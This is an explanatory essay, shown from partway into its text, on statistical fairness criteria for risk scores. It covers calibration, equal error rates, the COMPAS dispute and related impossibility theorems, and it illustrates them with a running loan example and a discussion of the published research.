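| Not rearrested, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| TPR | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had labelled black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. When ProPublica raised the cutoff to scores of 8 or more, the ratio grew to about three, which fits the pattern in the loan example. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the PPVs were about the same, meaning that a higher-risk label was followed by a new arrest about as often for black defendants as for white ones.

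Northpointe and ProPublica were both right about their figures, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how they could be. The argument starts from the people selected. With base rate *b*, TPR *t* and FPR *f*, a share *bt* of the group is selected correctly and a share (1 − *b*)*f* is selected wrongly. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of wrong selections per correct one, which also equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging for *f* gives

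*f* = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × *t*.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, *f* must be a different multiple of *t* in each group. The groups therefore can't have the same values for both error rates unless the PPV is 100%, which makes *f* zero, or the rule selects nobody who has outcome 1.

We can split the gap into these three factors using ProPublica's counts. The FPR of black defendants was 1.91 times that of white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63 to this ratio, black defendants' higher TPR a factor of 1.38, and their slightly higher PPV a factor of 0.85, which narrows the gap. So the difference in base rates alone would have produced a large gap even if COMPAS had identified the same share of reoffenders in both groups.

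Calibration and equal PPVs are easy to confuse. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still have unequal PPVs, because one group may have more people far above the cutoff. This happens with the lenient cutoff in the loan example, where the PPVs are 70.6% and 54.4%. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and Chouldechova found that its PPVs were also close at the disputed cutoffs, but its error rates differed at every cutoff.

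She also calculates how such a gap could affect defendants under a simple rule that gives people labelled high risk one sentence and everyone else a shorter one. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between black and white defendants equals the gap in FPRs times the difference between the two sentences. If the label added 12 months, the black defendants in this group would get sentences about 2.6 months longer on average, based on ProPublica's figures.

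Camp used the same data to check the 2025 theorem. COMPAS approximately satisfies both assumptions, and the ratio of black to white defendants rises with the score. At ProPublica's cutoff, the theorem sets a minimum for both error rate ratios. The ratio of false negative rates is 1.71 (minimum 1.31), and the ratio of false positive rates is 1.91 (minimum 1.25). Camp concludes that these measures respond strongly to how risk is distributed in each group, including among people far from the cutoff (a problem called infra-marginality). But Camp warns against using the theorem as an excuse not to check algorithms for harm.

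A later correction affected one side's evidence more than the other's. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a data-processing error left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's two-year dataset, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changed the PPVs and NPVs but had little effect on the error rates. The FPR is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the TPR only from people who did, so having too many reoffenders needn't change either rate. The PPV is calculated from people in both categories, so it depends on their proportions.

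### Conflicts that don't depend on a cutoff

A tool such as COMPAS gives a judge a score, and the judge may not apply any fixed cutoff. The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues still applies, because it concerns the scores themselves. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score can't have the same average in both groups for repayers and also for defaulters. In the loan example, repayers have an average score of 74% in H and 49% in L, and defaulters have an average of 38.5% in H and 22% in L. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score is nearly calibrated and both averages are nearly equal across groups, then either prediction must be close to perfect or the base rates must be close to equal. The theorem covers average scores, not decisions, so it is compatible with Reich and Vijaykumar's coarse calibrated scores, which a single cutoff can turn into decisions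 with equal error rates.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) later showed in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that the conflict remains under a much weaker condition than calibration. Their condition, base rate tracking, requires only that a group's average score exceed its base rate by the same amount in every group. If the lender in the example added 5 percentage points to everyone's score, the score would no longer be calibrated, but it would still track the base rates, with averages of 65% in H and 35% in L.

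The proof is short. Let *m*₁ be the average score of repayers and *m*₀ the average score of defaulters. A group's average score is *bm*₁ + (1 − *b*)*m*₀, so it exceeds the base rate by

*m*₀ − *b*(*m*₀ + 1 − *m*₁).

Suppose *m*₀, *m*₁ and the excess are the same in both groups. Then *b*(*m*₀ + 1 − *m*₁) must also be the same, so either the base rates are equal or the bracket is zero. The bracket is zero only if every defaulter scores 0% and every repayer scores 100%. The result also holds if the condition uses the ratio of the average score to the base rate instead of the difference.

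Base rate tracking conflicts with equal average scores for people with the same outcome, just as calibration does. Stewart and colleagues take seriously the objection that calibration is a demand for accuracy, which would make the original theorem a conflict between fairness and accuracy. Base rate tracking is harder to dismiss this way because it allows scores to be wrong, as long as they are wrong by the same amount on average in each group.

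### How much inequality has to remain

Impossibility theorems establish that some gap must exist, but a regulator would want to know its size. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for the total. It assumes a score that is calibrated for all applicants taken together, although not necessarily in each group:

calibration gaps + balance gaps = mean squared error × (L's share of repayers − L's share of defaulters).

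A calibration gap is the difference between L's and H's repayment rates at the same score. A balance gap is the difference between L's and H's average scores among people with the same outcome. The equation adds up weighted gaps, and a gap has more weight when it affects many people and both groups are well represented among them. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

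The three-band score shows where the budget comes from. L has 33.3% of the repayers and 63.6% of the defaulters, a difference of −0.303, and the mean squared error is 0.154. The budget is therefore −0.047. It can also be reached in steps:

1. The covariance between belonging to L and repaying, which measures how strongly they go together, is −0.075.
2. Repayers have an average score of 66% and defaulters 28%. The score thus reproduces 38 points of the 100-point difference between them, and accounts for 38% of the covariance.
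3. The other 62%, or −0.047, has to appear as a gap between the groups. The score is calibrated in each group, so the whole amount consists of balance gaps.

For yes-or-no decisions, the calibration gaps become gaps in predictive values, and the balance gaps become gaps in the TPR and FPR. With a TPR of 74% and an FPR of 26% in both groups, the mean squared error is 0.191 and the budget is −0.058. Because the error rates are equal, the gaps in predictive values account for the whole budget. L's PPV is 26.1 percentage points lower than H's, which contributes −0.030 after weighting. The share of refused applicants who would have repaid is 21.4 points lower in L, which contributes the other −0.028.

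| Rule | Total | In error rates | In predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the top band | −0.056 | −0.036 | −0.020 |
| Approve the top two bands | −0.054 | −0.030 | −0.024 |
| Equalized odds at 74% and 26% | −0.058 | 0 | −0.058 |

Switching from one cutoff to equalized odds hardly changes the total, but the total then comes entirely from the predictive values. The lender makes 1,040 mistakes under each of the three rules, but the totals differ a little because they depend on the squared error, which, as Elzayn and Goldin note, can diverge from the share of correct decisions.

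The gaps in the "budget" don't all harm the same group, although the word suggests they do. When L has a lower TPR, L's repayers have a complaint. When L has a lower PPV, the people the lender approves in L are less likely to repay than those it approves in H, so any complaint would come from H. Yet both gaps are negative in the equation. Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel out, so a total near zero doesn't guarantee that every gap is small. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge the cancelling and say that it is not a moral claim.

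They tested the equation on four datasets: COMPAS, US census incomes, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. They trained four kinds of model on increasing amounts of the data. The sum of the gaps closely followed the predicted total and fell as the models became more accurate. Because the equation is an identity, it has to hold apart from sampling error, so this result mainly confirms that it is usable with real samples. As the models improved, the split between the kinds of gap shifted, and some gaps changed sign.

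In the second experiment, Elzayn and Goldin applied methods from the fairness software packages Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, along with their own model, which penalized balance gaps. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other and to make predictions less accurate, which increased the total gap. When the model penalized only the gap among people with outcome 1, the gap among people with outcome 0 also shrank in some datasets, but in the COMPAS data it moved so far that it changed sign.

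All of this assumes a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the conflict disappears, adapted here to loans. Suppose the outcome is the share of the loan that a borrower repays, spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The lender can tell only whether a borrower will repay more than half, so it predicts 75% for those who will and 25% for the rest. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half, membership is unrelated to how much people repay. The predictions are imperfect and the groups' average repayments differ. Yet borrowers with the same prediction repay the same amount on average in both groups, and borrowers who repay the same amount get the same prediction. This works only because the groups differ solely in how many of their borrowers repay more than half, which the lender can predict. If one group also repaid more within the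 upper half, the predictions would no longer be calibrated for both.

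## The case for equal error rates

A lender that can't predict perfectly can choose which gaps between H and L to close, but it can't close all of them. Supporters of equal error rates would close the gaps in the TPR and FPR and accept different predictive values. Their argument starts with applicants who would repay. Under the strict single cutoff, such an applicant has a 15% chance of a loan in L and a 64% chance in H.

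Hardt and colleagues ask who should carry the "burden of uncertainty". With one cutoff, most of it falls on creditworthy people in L, because the lender has too little information to tell them apart from L's many defaulters. Equal error rates move the burden to the lender, which has to make more bad loans in L. Hardt and colleagues think this is reasonable because the lender can collect better data or build a better model, and an applicant can't. If the lender is free to maximize profit, it may decide that a small group isn't worth the cost of studying and keep refusing its creditworthy members.

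On this view, L's over-representation is an acceptable result of the lender's inability to tell which people in L would default. L has 33.3% of the repayers but gets 42.4% of the loans, and the excess shrinks as the common false positive rate falls.

L's approvals also have a lower PPV. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive values matter mainly for what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do to them. Believing that something is unlikely doesn't always mean we should act as if it were false. For example, a doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby has caught rabies from a bat and still recommend the shots, because untreated rabies is fatal.

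Hellman also imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. If its errors are good grades for men who don't know the material, the exam doesn't treat men worse than women. It harms well-prepared students of both sexes, because their grades no longer distinguish them from the unprepared men (assuming that whoever reads the grades doesn't know the students' sex). Hellman accepts that unequal accuracy can be unfair, but says this depends on the direction of the errors, and that giving a group better scores than it deserves may be less troubling than giving it worse ones.

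### What equal false positive rates add

The argument about creditworthy applicants supports equal TPRs. It doesn't obviously support equal FPRs, which concern people who would default.

The case for equal false positive rates is clearest when being selected is a burden. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a tool that predicts reoffending, where we might insist that people who won't reoffend have the same chance of being labelled high-risk whatever their race. The false positive rate here measures how often the tool harms people who did nothing to warrant it.

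In lending, requiring equal FPRs stops a lender from equalizing TPRs carelessly. Suppose a lender approves only the 90% band in H, for a TPR of 63.75%. It could match this TPR in L by approving 63.75% of the group at random, but that would include about 893 defaulters. Approving L's 90% band and 73% of its middle band would reduce this to about 303, but L's FPR would still be 21.6%, about twice H's 10.6%. Both policies satisfy equal opportunity but violate equalized odds.

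Patty and Penn (2023) give conditions under which equal error rates amount to envy-freeness, roughly meaning that neither group would prefer the other's treatment. Equal TPRs alone don't ensure this, since under either of the policies above, a defaulter in H would have better odds in L.

With its present score, the lender can't lower L's FPR to 10.6% at that TPR. To equalize the FPRs while keeping the TPR, it would have to raise H's FPR to 21.6%, approving 173 defaulters in H instead of 85. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that an equalized-odds classifier must be as inaccurate for everyone as it is for the group it predicts worst, but they see this as a strong incentive to improve. A lender that knows little about a small group makes only a few extra bad loans under equal opportunity, whereas under equalized odds its decisions about everyone become less accurate, however small that group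 is.

But the 88 extra bad loans in H don't help any creditworthy person in L. Equal opportunity avoids this waste by letting the lender use its better predictions where it has them. Hardt and colleagues offer it as a weaker rule that usually costs less.

### Finding the best rule

Hardt and colleagues also showed how a lender can turn an existing score into decisions with equal error rates without retraining its model. The lender needs each applicant's score and group, and statistics on how scores and outcomes are distributed in each group.

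1. **Draw a curve for each group.** A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible cutoff. The strict and lenient cutoffs described earlier each give one point on each group's curve. Both curves start at zero, where the lender approves nobody, and end at 100%, where it approves everybody.
2. **Join the points.** The lender can reach any point on the straight line between two cutoffs by applying one cutoff to some applicants, chosen at random, and the other cutoff to the rest. With more randomness it can also reach any point between the curve and the diagonal, where decisions are no better than chance.
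3. **Find the overlap.** The lender can give both groups the same error rates only at points that lie under both curves. The upper edge of this region follows whichever curve is lower.
4. **Pick the best point for the costs.** The lender moves along the upper edge until the extra repayers it would approve are no longer worth the extra defaulters.

In the example, the curves cross three times between their ends, at FPRs of about 4%, 26% and 43%. At the middle crossing, the TPR is 74% in both groups. This is the best common point for the lender if a default costs between about 0.55 and 1.9 times what a repaid loan earns. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the lender does best under equalized odds by approving nobody.

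To reach the middle crossing, the lender approves everyone in the 90% band in both groups, then uses a lottery for the 50% band. It approves 30.75% of H's 50% band, or 246 people, and 88.5% of L's, or 708 people. Half of the people approved by lottery would repay. Adding the 90% band gives the same totals as in the earlier equalized odds example.

The lottery is awkward because two people in H with identical records can get different answers. A score with many more values would reduce the need for it. Where two continuous curves cross, one fixed cutoff per group is enough. With a continuous score, equal opportunity never needs a lottery, because the lender only needs to find the cutoff in each group that gives the chosen TPR.

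Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting the decisions after training is no worse than building fairness into the model from the start, provided the score is the most accurate one the data allow. The best equalized-odds rule then depends only on the score and the group. If the score is less accurate, the extra loss is limited by how far its distribution differs from the most accurate score's among people with the same group and outcome. The researchers still recommend the adjustment only when the lender can no longer improve its data.

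### What the rules cost in a credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American FICO credit scores from 2003. The data classed people by race as Asian, black, Hispanic or white. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which means it loses about 4.6 times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan (82/18). They calculated the highest profit the lender could make under each of five rules.

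| Rule | What the lender does | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Sets the most profitable cutoff for each race | 100% |
| Race-blind | Sets one cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equalizes TPRs | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Equalizes TPRs and FPRs | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | Equalizes selection rates | 69.8% |

Under the two most profitable rules, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal opportunity removes that gap but costs the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit. Equalizing the false positive rates as well raises the cost to 19.8%, mainly because the scores predict default better for white people than for the other groups and equalized odds prevents the lender from using that extra accuracy. The lender also becomes more cautious, which makes loans slightly harder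 to get for creditworthy people of every race.

The percentages don't estimate what a real lender would lose, because an 18% chance of falling behind on some account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly. The study does establish that equalized odds can cost considerably more than equal opportunity when a score is less accurate for some groups.

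### Unequal error rates as a warning

Hellman's case for looking at error rates starts from how courts weigh mistakes. If juries could convict black defendants when guilt was more likely than not, but white defendants only when it was beyond reasonable doubt, that would clearly be racial discrimination. We can also express a standard of proof as a ratio of mistakes, as the jurist William Blackstone did when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Hellman therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the FPR to the false negative rate across groups, and calls equal ratios error ratio parity. Equalized odds guarantees error ratio parity, but two groups can have the same ratio with different error rates.

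Hellman concedes that unequal ratios don't prove unfairness, and the loan example shows why. The lender weighs the two mistakes identically in both groups, but under the strict cutoff the false positive rate is 0.29 times the false negative rate in H and 0.008 times in L.

Hellman treats a large difference in error rates between groups as a reason to investigate. The outcome records may be faulty, or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice even though its records are accurate. Suppose black people more often leave school early because their schools were worse, and leaving school early predicts reoffending. A risk tool that uses schooling would then treat people worse now because they were treated unfairly before.

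Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, would judge such a tool by its effect on a minority as a whole, including people who benefit from less crime. Hellman replies that a benefit to other members of the group doesn't make up for unfairness to the people the tool scores. If an exam wrongly gives well-prepared men low grades, they aren't compensated when other men face less competition for jobs.

Hellman takes unequal error rates seriously but doesn't endorse Hardt and colleagues' method. She recommends making errors less harmful and predictions more accurate, if necessary by using race to decide which other data to consider. She argues that separate cutoffs by race would be unlawful in the American criminal justice tools she discusses.

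Hardt and colleagues are also cautious about what their criterion can show. They describe two situations:

- In the first, the lender has a good measure of creditworthiness that is related to race only through repayment. It can predict better still by adding race or a proxy for it, which looks like racial profiling. Equalized odds removes the addition.
- In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, and wealth differs by race. Scoring people on wealth doesn't seem directly discriminatory, but it violates equalized odds. To comply, the lender has to adjust the scores by race, which Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action.

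They construct the two cases so that groups, outcomes and scores have identical statistics. No test that uses only these three can distinguish profiling from scoring on wealth, so they want violations to prompt closer study of how the score works. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher similarly argues that it is a mistake to treat statistical criteria in general as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness.

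### Getting equal error rates from one cutoff

Hardt and colleagues' method requires a decision-maker who is willing to treat the groups differently. Reich and Vijaykumar consider a designer who supplies scores to a lender that cares only about profit. If the scores are calibrated within each group, the lender gains nothing by considering group membership, so it applies the same cutoff to everyone. The designer therefore has to construct calibrated scores that give equal error rates at that cutoff.

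The decisions must meet the condition described earlier: in each group, the PPV must be at least as high as the cutoff, and the NPV must be higher than 1 minus the cutoff. The designer can check this from the cutoff *c*, the common TPR *t* and FPR *f*, and each group's odds of repaying, *b*/(1 − *b*), which are 1.5 in H and 0.43 in L:

*t*/*f* ≥ *c*/(1 − *c*) ÷ (L's odds)

(1 − *f*)/(1 − *t*) > (H's odds) × (1 − *c*)/*c*

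The first line gives the PPV condition only for L, and the second gives the NPV condition only for H, because these are the harder ones to meet. Both conditions must hold at the same point, which must lie under both ROC curves. Better data raise the curves and make more points available.

At a TPR of 74% and an FPR of 26%, the conditions hold for cutoffs between about 34.5% and 55%. A lender with a cutoff of 60% would reject everyone in L, because the PPV of L's approved group is only 55%. For this lender, the designer would have to choose a different point, and the highest possible common TPR is 40%, with an FPR of 11.4%. A stricter lender can therefore have equal error rates and calibrated scores only if it approves far fewer creditworthy people.

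Reich and Vijaykumar find suitable scores in two stages. They first choose the error rates that cost the lender least among those that meet the conditions. They then reassign people's scores, partly at random, so that the new scores are calibrated, produce those error rates, and stay as close as possible to the original predictions. Applying this method to COMPAS with a cutoff of 54% removed the racial gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

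They also tried a looser version that equalizes only true positive rates, using the same US household survey as Reich, with the more educated group as H. A bad loan costs the hypothetical lender ten times as much as a missed good one, so it lends only to applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above about 90%.

| Score | Lender's loss | TPR in H and L | FPR in H and L |
|---|---|---|---|
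| Most accurate, all data | 0.517 | 79.5%, 66.1% | 34.1%, 25.5% |
| Calibrated with equal TPRs, all data | 0.532 | 72.7%, 72.7% | 29.9%, 33.9% |
| Most accurate, sensitive data left out | 0.591 | 60.3%, 51.8% | 20.2%, 23.0% |

Equalizing the true positive rates raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Leaving out sensitive data, a common way to try to make a score fair, raised the loss by 14% and reduced both groups' chances. Hardt and colleagues' method gave the same error rates and loss as the calibrated score, so calibration did not add to the lender's loss here. Group L was slightly over-represented, with about 0.77 approvals per repayer compared with 0.75 in group H.

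Pleiss and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion because they required the score itself to satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. They define a score's FPR as the average score among people with outcome 0, and its false negative rate as the average of 1 minus the score among people with outcome 1. For a calibrated score,

false negative rate = (1 − *b*)/*b* × FPR.

When base rates differ, a calibrated score can have false positive and false negative rates that both match across the groups only if those rates are zero, which is another way to reach Kleinberg and colleagues' result. A calibrated score that makes errors can therefore match at most one of the two, such as the false negative rate.

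Even then, the only way to meet the requirement may be to make one group's predictions worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen people with their group's base rate, which preserves calibration. Suppose better data raised the average score of L's repayers to 70%. H's repayers average 74%, so the designer could equalize the two by giving about 30% of H, chosen at random, the group's base rate of 60%. This wouldn't work with the present data, because L's repayers average 49% and H's would still average 60% if everyone in H received the base rate.

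Pleiss and colleagues prove that when this random withholding is possible, no method does better, yet they call it unsatisfactory, especially in health care and criminal justice. They suggest it may be best to choose between calibration and equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar's scores avoid the conflict because only the resulting decisions have equal error rates. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, instead weaken calibration. Every calibrated score meets their condition, Spanning, which is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

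### Different chances at the same predicted risk

A refused applicant from H's middle band can reasonably object that someone from L with the same 50% chance of repaying would probably have got the loan. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness does not require equal error rates, or any of the other usual statistical criteria except one.

The strength of the objection depends on what gives someone a claim to a loan. *Fair Equality of Chances*, a conference poster, proposes that people who are equal in whatever justifies a benefit should have the same expectation of receiving it, regardless of their group. If the justification is that a person would actually repay, this principle leads to equalized odds. If it is the person's predicted chance of repaying, the lender has to treat the two middle bands alike.

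Supporters of equal error rates compare applicants by their actual outcomes. A 50% score describes what the lender can work out from its records, but the applicant would either repay or default. If two people would both repay, supporters see no reason why one should have worse odds of getting a loan because the lender's data are less helpful about that person's group.

However, equalized odds doesn't give each repayer the same chance of a loan either, because the 74% is an average. In H, 64% of repayers are certain of a loan, 33% have a 30.75% chance, and 3% have none. In L, 15% are certain, 67% have an 88.5% chance, and 18% have none. Supporters can answer that the 50% is also an average, since it describes everyone with similar records and would change if the lender recorded something else. That weakens the objection, but the lender knows an applicant's score when it decides and doesn't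 know whether they would repay.

Another reply, from Lippert-Rasmussen in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, is that we don't usually think an ordinary hiring process is unfairly biased just because it isn't calibrated across groups, and it is hard to see why an algorithm should have to meet a higher standard. This counts against calibration as a general requirement of fairness, but it doesn't address the complaint of the applicant in H's middle band, which is about their chances of a loan rather than what the scores mean.

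Hardt and colleagues' argument about the burden of uncertainty also needs a qualification. In Reich and Vijaykumar's survey example, equalizing the TPRs raised the lender's costs by about 3%, but it also cut the approval rate of H's reliable payers from 79.5% to 72.7%. Some of the burden therefore moved from L's creditworthy applicants to H's, who can't improve the lender's data either. Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument is most convincing when the lender could learn more about L at a reasonable cost. If it couldn't, no investment by the lender would remove the harm to the creditworthy people it refuses in H.

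## The case for one cutoff at the same predicted risk

Several researchers, including Corbett-Davies and Goel, would side with the refused applicant from H's middle band. They think a lender should treat people alike if their predicted chance of repaying is the same, and that gaps in error rates mostly reflect how those chances are distributed in each group.

The score may need to include group membership to be accurate. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who applied one cutoff to those scores would in effect hold women to a stricter standard than men.

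### What one cutoff maximizes

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, made the case with a proof about jailing defendants before trial, where selection is a burden. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let *c* be the harm and expense of jailing one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Jailing that person has an expected net benefit of *p* − *c*. The total net benefit is largest when the court jails everyone whose *p* is above *c* and releases everyone else, regardless of group.

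If the court must also equalize FPRs, the best rule still uses cutoffs, but each group has its own. Suppose a court jails ten people with a 20% risk while releasing people from the same group with a 60% risk. Eight of the ten would commit no violent crime if released. The court could instead release all ten and jail 20 of the higher-risk people, eight of whom would also commit no violent crime if released. The group's FPR would stay the same, but the court would be holding 12 people who would have committed a violent crime, instead of two. So any rule that jails lower-risk people in a group while releasing higher-risk ones can be improved.

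These separate cutoffs will usually differ from *c*, so equalizing FPRs usually makes decisions worse. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much worse with ProPublica's data on 3,377 black and white defendants, counting only rearrests for violent crimes within two years as reoffending. They used their own model, trained without race, because it predicted slightly better than COMPAS. For a randomly chosen reoffender and non-reoffender, their model gives the reoffender the higher score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Every rule they compared jails 30% of defendants.

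| Requirement | Share of jailed defendants whom one cutoff would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal FPRs | 14% | 7% |
| Equal selection rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cutoff also produces large disparities. It results in jail for 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who would not commit a violent crime, the figures are 32% and 14%.

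The 7% is an estimate for equal false positive rates alone, in one county at one rate of detention. The figure for full equalized odds would be at least as high, because that also requires equal true positive rates. The calculation leaves out long-term effects, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues say it is unclear which policy is best in any given situation.

Corbett-Davies and Goel later argued that equal FPRs can harm both groups. If the best cutoff for everyone in Broward County were a 25% risk, equalizing the FPRs would mean jailing white defendants above 17% and black defendants only above 31%. (One sentence in their paper swaps these two figures, but their conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard requires this order.) Some low-risk white defendants would go to jail, and some high-risk black defendants would go free. Since most victims of violent crime know the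 offender, black communities would bear much of the harm from those releases. Hellman's reply to Huq applies here too, since a safer neighbourhood doesn't compensate a harmless person who is in jail.

### What error rates measure

We could check whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard by comparing the applicants in each group who only just get a loan, known as the people at the margin. The true and false positive rates instead average over everyone with a given outcome, including people far from the cutoff, so economists call these rates infra-marginal.

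Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a change in policing, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose police arrest 100 people from one group, 50 of whom would commit no violent crime if released. A court jails 20 of those 50, so the FPR is 40%. Police then start arresting people from this group for minor drug offences. They arrest 50 more, none of whom would commit a violent crime, and the court releases them all. The FPR falls to 20 out of 100, or 20%, although the same 20 people are still in jail and the group has suffered 50 more arrests.

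The TPR can change in the same way. Suppose 600 more people from L, each with a 10% chance of repaying, applied to a lender that approves the top two bands. The lender would refuse them all, and L's TPR would fall from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the lender's decisions about everyone else would stay the same.

A gap in error rates is also weak evidence that the data are worse for one group. In Broward County, the score ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% among white ones, even though black defendants had a much higher FPR. Corbett-Davies and Goel then made the scores of black defendants less informative by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. This lowered the FPR, but by the time it matched that of white defendants, the score ranked such pairs of black defendants correctly only 57% of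 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument that requiring equal error rates encourages better data, at least for a requirement that covers only FPRs.

The 2023 version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper includes a proof that, for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, the best common cutoff gives unequal false positive rates. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions are so rare that a small random change to the distributions would remove them. False positive rates can differ even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, and the group with more people at high risk had the higher false positive rate.

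Economists first encountered this problem when studying human decisions, such as police searches. They couldn't observe the standard an officer applied, so they tried to infer it from the results. An auditor with access to an algorithm can look up the cutoff.

PPVs have the same weakness, and comparing them can lead to the wrong conclusion about which group had an easier time. When the lender approves the top two bands, it uses the same cutoff for both groups and refuses 18% of L's repayers but only 3% of H's. Yet 46% of its borrowers in L default, compared with 29% in H, so an investor might conclude that L had the easier time.

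Comparing PPVs can make a lender appear to favour L even when it is discriminating against L by holding it to a stricter standard. If the lender approved all of H's middle band but only half of L's, L's TPR would fall to 48%, yet 42% of L's borrowers would still default, against 29% of H's. Northpointe defended COMPAS by comparing PPVs, which couldn't settle whether the tool held both groups to the same standard.

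### Equality by making people worse off

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that a decision-maker can achieve equality by making one group worse off without helping the other, which philosophers call levelling down. The lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan has a strong incentive to level down.

With one cutoff, this lender approves 765 repayers in H and 90 in L. If the law required equal TPRs and left the level to the lender, it would profit most by lowering H's TPR to L's 15%. It would then approve only 180 repayers in H, and nobody in L would gain. Its profit, counting each repaid loan as 1 and each default as −6, would fall from 285 to 90. Raising L's TPR to H's 63.75% would produce a loss of about 1,180. Under full equalized odds, the lender would do best by approving nobody.

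A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum TPR, but the lender would stop lending unless someone covered the loss. The objection is weaker when defaults cost less. If a default costs only what a repaid loan earns, the lender makes the same profit with the strict cutoff, the lenient cutoff, or equalized odds at a 74% TPR and a 26% false positive rate. Equalized odds gives both groups higher TPRs than the strict cutoff and lower TPRs than the lenient one.

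Equalized odds may be an inefficient way to select more people from a disadvantaged group. The 2023 version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper simulates a college with 250,000 places and one million applicants. The college wants to admit students who are likely to graduate and also wants more students from a disadvantaged group. For every policy that satisfied a version of equalized odds, another available policy did better on both aims.

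The college should take the strongest applicants first within each group. With one cutoff per group, it can equalize both error rates only where the groups' ROC curves cross, and a crossing would fill exactly the available places only by coincidence. Otherwise, to equalize both rates, it has to admit some weaker applicants ahead of stronger ones from the same group. The loan example does not have this problem at 74% and 26%, because the curves cross there.

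Corbett-Davies and Goel don't defend a single cutoff in every situation, because the better policies in the simulation can have a different cutoff for each group. They accept separate cutoffs when a decision has wider benefits, such as a diverse student body. Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved more generally in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for many measures of group fairness, the best compromises between a decision-maker's goals and fairness use separate cutoffs for each group on people's predicted chance of success. One cutoff is therefore best for a lender that gives group fairness no weight, but a lender that gives it some weight will often need two.

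Wilms and Heitz also found that some fairness measures can favour people with a lower chance of success over people with a higher one. Requiring equal PPVs might have this effect. A lender that approves the top two bands could bring H's PPV down to L's by refusing 750 of the 850 people in H's top band, but it would then turn away most of its best applicants.

### Would anyone be better off in the other group?

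Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. For Long, the moral question is where to put the cutoff, because a cutoff reflects how a decision-maker weighs false positives against false negatives. Groups may need different cutoffs if mistakes hurt them differently, but not just because their base rates differ. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that jail before trial is worse for black defendants and their communities.

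Long imagines a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a class. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. When the teacher gives a B, it is correct 80% of the time in both sections.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Of which the paper deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| Papers that deserved an A | 20 | 10 |
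| Share of those that got a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B complains that they were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as students in section 1. Long replies that this student has no reason to want to be in section 1, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way there. If nobody has a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain that their own group was treated unfairly. If the teacher graded section 1 slightly more harshly, the student should prefer section 2, even though the error rate in section 2 could still be higher.

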